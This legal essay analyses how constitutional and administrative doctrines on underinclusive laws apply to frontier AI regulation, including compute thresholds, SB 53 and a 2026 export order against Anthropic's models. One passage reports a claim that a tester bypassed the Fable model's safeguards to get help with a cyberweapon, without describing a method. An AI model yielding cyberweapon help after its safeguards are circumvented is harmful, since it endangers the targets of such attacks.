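Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein developed the point in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written while SB 1047 was before the legislature. They said that no human writes the weights or can read them. They also argued that the model's answers are not its developer's speech, because a developer builds a general system to produce countless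 statements that the developer has never considered and may not endorse. In their view, SB 1047 restricted weights because of what the weights enable people to do, and a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. Salib makes a related argument that the First Amendment protects tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers, but less strongly than speech.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replied that a language model's weights are data representing a body of human speech. The weights are unreadable as raw numbers, but so is a digital photograph until software decodes it. Developers choose the speech a model is trained on and how much weight to give each part. In Paradis's example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v.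 NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curated compilations of other people's speech as expression.

Under this theory, Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws that target the size, development or distribution of language models. That would probably include a law with a compute threshold, which selects models by the amount of computing used to train them. But Paradis accepts that some national security laws survive strict scrutiny, and does not extend the theory to models of things like protein folding.

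In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) focuses on outputs, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design guardrails. If courts accept this, they could review a duty to change a model's behaviour after a failed safety test more closely than the duty to run the test.

The older precedents favour intermediate scrutiny. The EFF, a digital rights group, cites its 1990s challenge to export controls on encryption software for the principle that "code is speech". But the Ninth Circuit withdrew its 1999 ruling for the encryption researcher Daniel Bernstein when it agreed to rehear the case, and never issued a replacement. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the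 program did. A state that restricts a model for helping people build weapons can make the same argument. Dean Ball, a policy writer, wants courts to protect frontier AI as expression, but he too urged supporters to "move beyond" the "code is speech" slogan, in a post quoted in TheZvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

The speech theory is most likely to succeed against restrictions on open-weight releases, because putting a file online for anyone to download resembles publishing more than selling access to a server does. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concluded that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech but recommended that any licensing system include First Amendment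 protections. This caution makes sense because requiring approval before speech is a prior restraint, which courts accept only with clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a gap in the law's coverage helps the challenger only if it is large enough to show that the law does little good. If a court treated model weights as speech and applied strict scrutiny, the state would have to justify each exemption with evidence. A duty to protect weights from theft is easier for the state to defend than a restriction on releasing them, because it doesn't stop a developer from training or publishing anything.

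### Rules that burden no speech

A company without a speech claim must rely mainly on the Equal Protection Clause, under which courts usually apply rational-basis review in business cases. Gaps in a law matter little under that standard, as *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows. Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, reasoning that the legislature might have seen ready-made glasses as a different or less urgent problem.

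The Court went further in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), which concerned a federal law that required cable systems to obtain local franchises but exempted some that served buildings under common ownership. The Court held that a challenger must disprove every conceivable reason for such a distinction, including reasons Congress never considered, and that the government needs no evidence. Where a legislature has to draw a line somewhere, the line's exact position is "virtually unreviewable".

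Even if a company proved that a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations was as dangerous as its own, it could still lose under this standard. The state could say that compute is easy to measure, or that it wanted to start with the largest developers. Newsom's warning about small models would make no difference, because a court would not weigh it against the state's reasons.

There are several exceptions, and in some of them the gaps decided the case. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for nursing homes or fraternity houses. The city's worries about crowding and safety applied to those buildings too, and the Supreme Court concluded that the permit requirement rested on prejudice. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Court allowed a "class of one" claim by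 a homeowner who alleged that a village had singled her out for no rational reason. A frontier AI law aimed at one disliked company could face either argument.

The Ninth Circuit has also struck down an ordinary business exemption. California licensed pest controllers partly so that even those who did not use pesticides would know about them. It exempted people who removed animals such as bats and raccoons without pesticides, but not those who removed mice, rats or pigeons. In *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008), the court found this irrational because the exempt workers were more likely to encounter pesticides than the regulated ones. An AI company would similarly need to show that an exemption contradicts the law's own reason for regulating. SB 53's exclusion of specialized biological models might seem to do so, but the state could respond that far more people use general-purpose models.

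### The commerce clause

A state AI law can also face a challenge under the commerce clause, which courts read as limiting the burdens states may place on interstate trade. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court strikes down an even-handed law only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. A gap in the law can reduce those benefits, as it did in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). Illinois defended a law on company takeovers as protection for shareholders, but had exempted companies buying back their own shares. The Supreme Court said the exemption undermined this justification, and struck down the law.

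An AI company could likewise argue that SB 53 does little for Californians if they can still use equally capable models from exempt developers. But the company would first have to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Six justices kept some form of the *Pike* test, and four thought the producers had not even alleged a substantial burden.

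Frontier developers would struggle to win a commerce clause claim because they can publish one framework for the whole country, and New York deliberately copied California's threshold. X Corp. included such a claim in its 2023 complaint but did not rely on it when it asked for a preliminary injunction.

Discrimination against other states is a more serious objection than an excessive burden. New York's research exemption might count as discrimination because it covers only universities in the state. A challenger making this objection would need to show that the favoured universities compete with the excluded institutions.

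The federal government may bring such cases itself. Following a December 2025 executive order, the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. The order named interstate commerce as one possible ground. Baker Botts noted that the task force must sue and persuade a court to displace a state law.

### Federal agencies and the June 2026 order

Gap arguments work better against federal agencies than against legislatures. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or capricious, and courts have long held that an agency must treat similar cases alike unless it gives a legitimate reason for the difference. The agency must have given that reason when it acted, whereas under *Beach* a judge can uphold a statute for a reason the legislature never gave.

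Export controls are largely exempt from this rule because Congress excluded decisions made under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the ordinary provisions for judicial review. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic shows how much that exclusion can matter.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it immediately needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

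The dispute centred on whether Fable was unusually dangerous. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained help with a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. The EFF explicitly objected to this gap, complaining that similar models faced only a voluntary testing scheme.

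In an ordinary agency case, this would have been a strong argument. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Commerce would have needed to show either that Fable differed from GPT-5.5, or that the department was acting on the first credible report and would treat the next such report the same way. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it.

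Without ordinary review, a challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that on June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The dispute is partly about whether letting someone use a model "releases" its technology. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on that reading, because a user sees answers but never the weights, and Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. This argument doesn't depend on whether the department treated AI companies differently. Courts rarely grant such claims when Congress has closed off ordinary review, and the government can argue that lifting the order made the case moot.

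The gap can also support a constitutional claim, as evidence of the government's motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then publicly celebrated the export order. A company in that position could argue that the government was punishing its speech, and cite the rival models that the order left untouched. Judges often defer to the government on national security, but not always. By June, a court had issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, according to the EFF.

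The administration's later "voluntary framework" for frontier models poses a different obstacle. Officials reportedly finalized it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers as unknown. If a company doesn't know how officials chose those models, it cannot easily show that they treated similar models differently. The government could also argue that a voluntary framework imposes no requirements for a court to review.

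### Likely standards for each duty

The standards below are predictions, since courts have not settled most of these questions for frontier AI.

| Duty or action | Likely standard | Weight of a gap argument |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing basic facts about a model | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Very low under *Zauderer*; moderate under *Central Hudson* |
| Publishing safety frameworks and risk assessments | *Central Hudson*; possibly strict scrutiny, especially in the Ninth Circuit | Moderate; high under strict scrutiny |
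| Reporting incidents to the state | Lenient review if incidental to safety rules; otherwise as for published facts | Low to moderate |
| Testing and securing models | Rational basis; intermediate scrutiny if the duty burdens expression | Very low, unless the exemption contradicts the law's own reason |
| Withholding release | Intermediate scrutiny; strict scrutiny if weights are speech | Moderate; high if weights are speech |
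| Any state duty challenged under the commerce clause | *Pike*, once the challenger shows a substantial burden | Low |
| Ordinary federal agency decision | Arbitrary-or-capricious review | High if the agency gave no reason for the difference |
| Export-control order | Constitutional claims and limits on legal authority | Low alone; useful as evidence of motive |

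## Apply the free speech cases on rules with gaps

The US Supreme Court has taken two seemingly conflicting positions on gaps in speech laws. It has repeatedly said that the First Amendment contains no free-standing rule against underinclusive laws, yet in 2011 it said that one law's gaps alone were enough to strike it down. The decisions are easier to reconcile when one considers what each law covered, what it left out, and what reason the government gave.

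### Gaps that contradicted the government's reason

In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Florida law against naming victims of sexual offences in an "instrument of mass communication". A newspaper had printed a rape victim's name after police included it in a report they left in a pressroom, and a jury awarded her $75,000 in compensation. The law did not cover gossip, even when someone maliciously spread a victim's name among her neighbours and colleagues. The majority thought such gossip could hurt a victim as much as a news story, so it doubted that the law served victims' privacy. It reversed the award partly for that reason, and partly because the police had released the name themselves and the law made publishers liable whatever the circumstances.

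The majority also wrote that the "mass scope of disclosure is not an acceptable surrogate for injury". Justice Byron White replied in dissent that legislators could reasonably think gossips less harmful than the mass media. A company attacking a compute threshold could similarly argue that the amount of computing is not an acceptable surrogate for danger.

Justice Antonin Scalia would have decided the case on the gap alone. In his view, a law cannot be protecting an interest of the highest order if it leaves "appreciable damage" to that interest unprohibited. Later majorities adopted that phrase, and courts applying strict scrutiny now usually start with it.

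In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) applied strict scrutiny to a California law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors. California relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson. Anderson had testified in a similar case that violent games affected children about as much as violence on television. He had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, and even from a picture of a gun. California restricted none of those, and it let children have any violent game that a parent, aunt or uncle was willing to give them. The majority concluded that California had singled out game sellers without a persuasive reason. The challengers didn't need to prove for themselves that the exempt media were comparable, because the state's main expert had already done so.

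Gilbert, Arizona, regulated outdoor signs by type. It let "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet stand indefinitely, while signs directing people to an event such as a church service were limited to six square feet and could go up only 12 hours beforehand. A small church that met in borrowed buildings sued after the town cited it for leaving its signs up too long. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the rules depended on each sign's message. The town said it wanted to reduce clutter and protect drivers, but it hardly restricted larger signs that caused the same clutter. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, Justice Clarence Thomas thought a sharply worded ideological sign was more likely to distract a driver than directions to a church.

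### Gaps as one reason among several

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the case about notices in pregnancy clinics, is especially useful to an AI company because it concerned compelled speech. California wanted low-income women to know about services the state paid for, but it required the notice only from clinics that specialized in family planning or pregnancy and also offered certain listed services. According to the opinion, California had nearly 1,000 community clinics serving more than 5.6 million patients a year, and the law left out most of them without explanation.

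California also exempted clinics that could enrol women in the state's programmes on the spot. It argued that their patients had less need of a notice. The majority held the state to its stated aim of telling women that the programmes existed, and saw no evidence that the exempt clinics were more likely to tell them. A state defending an AI law may likewise find it hard to replace the aim in its statute with one that better fits the law's gaps.

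The majority said that the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, both because of its exemptions and because California could have advertised the services itself. A state cannot substitute its own advertising for a developer's safety framework, because only the developer knows what it does to control its models.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994) shows why a challenger may not want to win by pointing to a rule's gaps. Ladue, a suburb of St. Louis, banned signs at homes, with ten exemptions, including for-sale signs and hazard warnings. Margaret Gilleo had put a small sign in her window that read "For Peace in the Gulf". The justices said that exemptions can make a government's reason for a rule less credible, and that Ladue's exemptions showed the city considered some signs too important to ban.

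But the justices assumed that the exemptions were lawful and struck down the sign ban because it suppressed too much speech. If the gaps had been the only defect, Ladue could have fixed it by repealing the exemptions, and Gilleo still couldn't have displayed her sign. An AI developer that objects to publishing a safety framework at all should likewise challenge the duty itself and use the gaps as supporting evidence.

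### Laws that survived with gaps

Florida forbids judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, but their campaign committees may ask for it, and the candidates may write thank-you notes to donors. Lanell Williams-Yulee, who had signed a fundraising letter, argued that these permitted practices damaged public trust in judges as much as her letter did. In *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule under strict scrutiny. They reasoned that a personal request creates a different and more severe risk because the candidate who makes it might later rule on the donor's case.

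Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a gap can show either that the government is not pursuing its stated interest or that the law doesn't advance it. But policymakers may concentrate on their most pressing concerns. A gap becomes a First Amendment problem when the government leaves unregulated something that affects its stated interest "in a comparable way". Florida's rule had no exceptions for personal requests, and the majority saw no sign of a hidden motive.

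The decision also helps governments meet their burden of proof. Scalia, now in dissent, pointed out that Florida had not banned candidates from asking for personal gifts. Roberts answered partly that there was no reason to think candidates were in the habit of doing so. A state could similarly argue that it need not regulate small models until someone shows they are dangerous. But the majority asked for little evidence that requests from candidates themselves were worse, because public confidence in judges is hard to measure. A court may expect more evidence about AI models, since developers and governments can test them.

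TikTok challenged the federal law that required its Chinese parent company to sell it or see it shut out of the United States. The law named TikTok and created a separate procedure for other apps under foreign control. TikTok argued that the law had a gap because some apps outside it could collect just as much data about Americans. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected the argument. It thought Congress had good reason to single out an app that had 170 million American users and an owner that China could compel to hand over data. The Court also deferred to Congress's predictions about national security and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

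TikTok also objected that the law exempted sites for product and travel reviews. The justices did not decide whether this exemption made the law content-based, because it applied only to the separate procedure, not to the provision naming TikTok. A developer challenging an AI law should therefore check that the exemption it attacks applies to the duty it wants to escape.

The closest case to a compute threshold is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than one third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Search engines are exempt, and most social media sites fall below the one-third threshold, although children can find pornography on both. Under intermediate scrutiny, the majority thought Texas could reasonably treat sites with a higher proportion of such material as worse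 for children, and could treat search engines differently because they have less control over the sites they link to.

A state could cite Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton to argue that a numerical threshold need not catch every source of harm. But the Texas threshold in that case measures the harmful material itself, while training compute is only a rough guide to danger.

The level of scrutiny mattered a great deal in *Paxton*. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and counted the law's underinclusiveness against Texas, according to a Harvard Law Review comment also titled *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. The comment argues that the Supreme Court's reason for choosing intermediate scrutiny applies only to sexual content, since no other material is protected for adults but unprotected for children. A state therefore couldn't use *Paxton* to obtain intermediate scrutiny for an AI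 law, but if a court chose that standard for another reason, the state could still rely on what the majority said about gaps.

### Commercial speech

Gaps have also defeated laws under *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test for commercial speech. *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995) concerned a federal ban on stating alcohol content on beer labels. The government wanted to stop brewers from competing to sell the strongest beer, but it allowed them to advertise alcohol content in most of the country. It also let makers of spirits print the figure on their labels and required it on labels for stronger wines. The Supreme Court held that the label ban could not directly advance the government's aim while the rest of the scheme worked against it.

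In *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Association v. United States* (1999), the government defended a ban on broadcast advertising for private casinos as a way to reduce the social costs of gambling. Congress had exempted casinos run by Native American tribes, among others. The justices thought the ban might only steer gamblers from one casino to another. They held unanimously that the government could not enforce it against broadcasters in Louisiana, where private casinos were legal, calling the ban "so pierced by exemptions and inconsistencies" that the government could not defend it.

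An AI company could make the same point about users who move from a regulated model to an exempt one. But both cases involved bans on truthful advertising, and a company with a duty to publish can still say whatever else it likes. If a court applies *Zauderer*, the more lenient test for factual disclosures, the two cases will help a challenger much less.

### Four questions to ask about a gap

The Supreme Court has never set out a formal test, but its decisions suggest four questions.

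1. **Does the gap leave appreciable damage to the stated interest?** The exempt activity must cause comparable harm, and enough of it to matter. In *NIFLA*, the law left out most of the clinics that could have informed women.
2. **Does the gap undercut the government's own reason?** The Court was most sceptical when the government's evidence or its other rules contradicted its explanation, as in *Brown* and *Coors*.
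3. **Does the line follow a message or favour a speaker?** In *Ladue*, the Court warned that exemptions can give one side of a debate an advantage. A clear example of a line based on viewpoint is the Colorado law described by Barnett and Blackman (2026), in *Chiles v. Salazar*. It forbids counsellors to try to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allows them to support a client's gender transition.
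4. **Is there a reason to start with what the law covers?** Florida and Texas both persuaded the Court that they had regulated the worse part of the problem.

The questions overlap, and a good answer to the fourth can make up for a bad answer to the first. Florida still allowed some conduct that damages public trust, but it had a plausible reason for thinking that personal requests did more damage. The government in *Greater New Orleans* had no similar explanation, since a tribal casino can harm a compulsive gambler as much as a private casino can.

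### The stricter rule for religion

A single exemption can have a much larger effect in a case about religious freedom. During the Covid-19 pandemic, California limited gatherings in private homes to three households, which prevented some people from holding Bible studies. The state allowed shops, hair salons, cinemas and indoor restaurants to bring more people together. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), the Supreme Court voted five to four to block the limit on religious gatherings. It held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a government treats "any comparable secular activity" more favourably than religious exercise.

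Under *Tandon*, a court decides whether two activities are comparable by the risk each poses to the government's asserted interest, not by people's reasons for gathering. The government can't defend a rule by showing that it treats other secular activities as harshly as religion. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that California had restricted religious and secular gatherings at home in the same way and that the majority had compared the wrong things.

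If *Tandon* applied to AI laws, a developer could obtain strict scrutiny by finding just one exempt model as risky as its own. Nearly every threshold would then face strict scrutiny, because any numerical threshold has close cases on both sides.

The rule does not simply carry over to speech because exemptions matter for different reasons in the two areas. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a neutral law that applies to everyone usually gets lenient review even if it burdens religion, so an exemption matters because it may show that the law does not apply to everyone. In a speech case, the level of scrutiny depends mainly on whether the law regulates content, and courts usually consider gaps later, when they examine how well the law fits its aim. Congress singled out TikTok by name, and the Court still applied only intermediate scrutiny. An exemption can lead to strict scrutiny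 in a speech case if it depends on what people say, as the sign categories in *Reed* did.

A developer can still borrow *Tandon*'s way of comparing risks, which closely resembles the test in *Williams-Yulee*. Roberts used a religion case there to explain how gaps in a law can reveal that its stated motive is false. The city of Hialeah, Florida, had banned ritual animal sacrifice, citing public health and animal welfare, while allowing many other practices that harmed both.

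### Disputes about the doctrine

Some justices have complained that the Court punishes governments for regulating too little. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the majority struck down a city's ban on certain racist and other bigoted "fighting words", a category of insults that the First Amendment does not protect. White agreed with the result but accused the majority of inventing an "underbreadth" doctrine, under which worthless speech goes unpunished until legislators write a broader ban. Justice John Paul Stevens also objected to making cities choose between banning all fighting words and banning none, because a city could reasonably think racist threats do distinctive harm. Scalia replied for the majority that the ban was invalid because it discriminated by content, and that the First Amendment contains no rule against underinclusiveness as such.

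Critics of *Williams-Yulee* complain, by contrast, that the Court was too lenient. Scalia accused the majority of applying only "the appearance of strict scrutiny". *The Significance of the Supreme Court's Williams-Yulee Decision*, from UC Davis School of Law, quotes that remark and finds the majority quite tolerant of underinclusiveness. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law*, in the Yale Law Journal, argues that the Court relaxed its usual tailoring analysis to save Florida's rule, and predicts significant effects on other areas of constitutional law. Roberts answered that Florida should not have to ban all fundraising in judicial elections to ban the most troubling kind.

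The doctrine is also hard to predict, and Calvert's *Underinclusivity and the First Amendment* describes it as slippery. Legislators may address a harm step by step, but a court may strike down a law if the step is too small to reduce the harm. The Supreme Court has never said how large a step must be. In *Florida Star* it rejected the argument that a partial ban was acceptable because it gave partial relief, while in *Williams-Yulee* it praised Florida for leaving more speech alone. The two rulings are consistent if gossip is as harmful as a news story and a committee's letter is less harmful than a judge's. But the justices made both comparisons largely by intuition, so a lawyer cannot be confident how they would rule on AI models.

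### A safety framework duty above 10^26 operations

Suppose a state requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework. The law has no revenue threshold, and its stated aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. A covered developer sues and points to models trained with fewer operations that it says are just as capable.

The developer would cite *Florida Star* to argue that the state has regulated a proxy for danger instead of the danger itself, because deaths caused with the help of an exempt model would damage the state's interest as much as any others. *Greater New Orleans* supports the further argument that the law may merely send dangerous users to exempt models.

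The state would reply that a framework also reduces accidents and thefts at the covered company, even if users switch to exempt models. It would also demand evidence that exempt models could contribute to a catastrophe, since *Williams-Yulee* allows a state to wait until a problem exists before regulating it.

The state would have a weaker case if its stated aim were to inform the public. Every exempt developer of a capable model would then leave the public uninformed, and the law would look more like the notice requirement in *NIFLA*. Preventing harm is easier to defend as an aim because each covered developer that plans more carefully contributes to it.

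If the state is California, the developer would compare Newsom's veto message to Anderson's testimony in *Brown*. But Anderson had measured existing effects of the exempt media, while Newsom's warning and the legislature's later finding about smaller developers were predictions. Test results from a state agency showing that exempt models had become dangerous would be much closer to Anderson's evidence.

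The state is in a strong position against claims that a compute threshold favours certain messages or speakers. The threshold applies equally to a company that warns about AI and one that dismisses the risk. It selects a small group of speakers, but that is allowed under *TikTok* when a special characteristic of the group justifies it. A developer would need other evidence of favouritism, such as a late change to the threshold that exempted one of its rivals.

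The outcome would therefore depend largely on why the state regulates only above 10^26. The state could argue that the largest training runs are the most likely to produce abilities nobody has seen before, and that exempting other developers compels less speech. *TikTok* and *Paxton* suggest that a court applying intermediate scrutiny would accept such a prediction if it was reasonable. The developer would probably lose unless it showed that exempt models accounted for a large share of the danger.

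Under strict scrutiny, the state could not rely on prediction alone. In *Brown*, California asked the Court to defer to its legislature's judgment about competing studies, and the majority refused because the state bore the risk of uncertainty. If a state had test results showing that the most dangerous abilities appear mainly above 10^26 operations, it could compare its law to Florida's rule for judges. Without them, its position would be much like California's in *Brown*, and the gap could help defeat the law.

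## Test whether a size threshold singles out a few speakers

A company can object to a threshold even if every exempt model is harmless. When a law applies to only a dozen companies, officials can threaten them with heavier burdens, and few others have a reason to resist. The companies may then stop criticising the government. The Supreme Court developed this objection in cases about newspaper taxes, where legislators had used size to decide who paid.

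### Two newspaper taxes

In 1934 Louisiana imposed a 2 percent tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers with a circulation above 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to only 13 papers. Four competing dailies with circulations "slightly less" than 20,000 paid nothing, as did 120 weeklies. All but one of the 13 taxed papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state's politics. Long and the governor sent legislators a circular that called the measure "a tax on lying".

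The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936). The justices did not mention the circular, but they called the tax a "deliberate and calculated device" to limit the circulation of information. They also found its form suspicious, because whether a paper owed the tax depended on its circulation and not on how much advertising it carried.

Minnesota's tax had no such history. In 1971 the state began taxing the paper and ink that publishers used, and in 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink each publication used in a year. Only 11 publishers, which produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed the tax that year. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected, or about two thirds.

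In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this tax too, although it saw no sign of a motive to censor apart from the tax's structure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, objected that Minnesota had created a special tax for the press and that the exemption left a handful of papers to pay it. Eight of the nine justices accepted the second objection. O'Connor explained that a government has trouble imposing a crushing tax on everyone because everyone will object, but if only a few publishers pay, the mere threat of a higher rate may deter them from criticising officials.

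Minnesota had argued that the exemption was fair because large papers imposed more social costs and could better afford to pay. O'Connor doubted the state's commitment to fairness because it gave no similar relief to small businesses outside the press. She thought the tax looked more like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers" than an attempt to help struggling ones. A challenger to SB 53 would quote this passage because California also justified its revenue threshold by ability to pay.

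### Differences that can justify unequal treatment

In 1987 Arkansas extended its general sales tax to cable television. Newspapers and magazines remained exempt, and satellite television services did not have to pay until 1989. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), O'Connor, again writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, held that this unequal treatment did not violate the First Amendment. The tax applied to most goods and many services, did not depend on what cable companies broadcast, and fell on about 100 cable systems offering a wide variety of programmes. She also relied on a 1946 decision that let Congress exempt small newspapers from federal wage law, which applied to businesses generally.

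Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the majority let states discriminate among media as long as the burdened group was not too "small", and that it did not explain which media deserve equal treatment. The justices have never set a minimum number. Eleven publishers were too few in Minnesota and 100 cable systems were enough in Arkansas, so a law that covers about a dozen AI developers is uncomfortably close to Minnesota's.

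But a small group can be a legitimate target if it differs from everyone else in a way that matters to the law's aim. A 1992 federal law required cable systems, but not some other services that delivered television, to carry local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court majority declined to apply strict scrutiny, holding that unequal treatment does not call for it when "some special characteristic" of the regulated medium justifies the difference. A cable operator controlled the wire into a subscriber's home and could silence a competing broadcaster "with a mere flick of the switch", and nobody had argued that the exempt services held similar power. The majority also noted that the law exempted only the smallest cable systems, those with fewer than 300 subscribers.

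O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the level of scrutiny. In her separate opinion, which the O'Connor Institute reproduces, she warned that laws singling out particular speakers are "substantially more dangerous" than general ones, even if they don't explicitly distinguish by content.

The government still had to produce evidence in *Turner*. Four justices wrote that it had to show that the harm to broadcasters was "real, not merely conjectural", and the Court sent the case back for further findings. A state defending an AI law may find it harder to show real harm than the government did in *Turner*, because the mass-casualty events that frontier laws aim to prevent have not happened.

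### Platform thresholds in Florida and Texas

Florida's S.B. 7072, enacted in 2021, restricted how social media companies moderate posts. It applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. Governor Ron DeSantis said when signing it that it would fight "big tech oligarchs" who silenced conservatives. The law originally exempted any company that owned and operated a theme park, which protected Disney, one of the state's best-known businesses. As Judge Kevin Newsom (2022), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Attorney General, State of Florida*, recounted, the state repealed the exemption after the lawsuit had begun and Disney executives had criticised another Florida law. (The judge shares a surname with California's governor.)

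The trial judge applied strict scrutiny to the whole act because of its "viewpoint-based motivation". The Eleventh Circuit (2022) disagreed because, under its precedents, a challenger cannot defeat an otherwise valid speech law by quoting the politicians who supported it. The court also refused to infer bias from the size threshold, since large platforms might have a special characteristic such as market power.

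The Eleventh Circuit still blocked the moderation rules, which it thought would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. But it reviewed the disclosure duties under *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual disclosures, and left nearly all of them in force, although they too applied only to large platforms. The one it blocked would have required platforms to give users a "thorough rationale" for every moderation decision. This ruling on disclosure is encouraging for a state that requires only large AI developers to publish safety documents.

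Florida repealed the theme-park exemption before the Eleventh Circuit ruled, so the judges did not have to decide whether it was lawful. The exemption would have been useful evidence for a challenger, because owning a theme park has no plausible connection to how fairly a company moderates posts. The repeal removed that defect but created another problem for Florida, because it took protection away from a company soon after the company had voiced criticism.

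Texas passed a similar law in 2021 for platforms with more than 50 million monthly U.S. users. A federal trial judge blocked it, noting that legislators had rejected an amendment to lower the threshold to 25 million. The amendment was meant to cover Parler and Gab, which were popular among conservatives. The Fifth Circuit upheld the law in 2022, reasoning that Texas could single out the largest platforms because of their market power and network effects (a service attracts more users because others already use it). The two appeals courts disagreed about whether states could regulate moderation, but neither applied strict scrutiny merely because a law covered only large platforms.

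The trade group NetChoice (2022) told the Supreme Court that Florida had singled out "a select group of private companies". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court vacated both appeals rulings because neither court had properly considered the full range of activities the laws covered. The majority did not decide whether a size threshold calls for stricter review. Lawyers can still cite what the two appeals courts wrote about size, but other judges don't have to follow it.

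### Newer laws with other triggers

No federal appeals court appears to have settled the question in 2025 or 2026, partly because some newer online-safety laws do not select companies by size. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for children on any service that offers such feeds as a significant part of its business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) that the law exempts services where users interact only through sales or consumer reviews, and feeds that exist mainly for cloud storage. A large platform cannot easily argue that this law singles it out for its size, because a small competitor with the same kind of feed has the same duties.

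A 2024 Florida law on children's accounts uses a numerical threshold based on children's behaviour. The law covers a platform only if, among other conditions, at least a tenth of its daily users under 16 average at least two hours a day on it. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and let Florida enforce the law while the case continued. Children's hours of use are much more closely related to the harm Florida was worried about than a company's revenue would have been.

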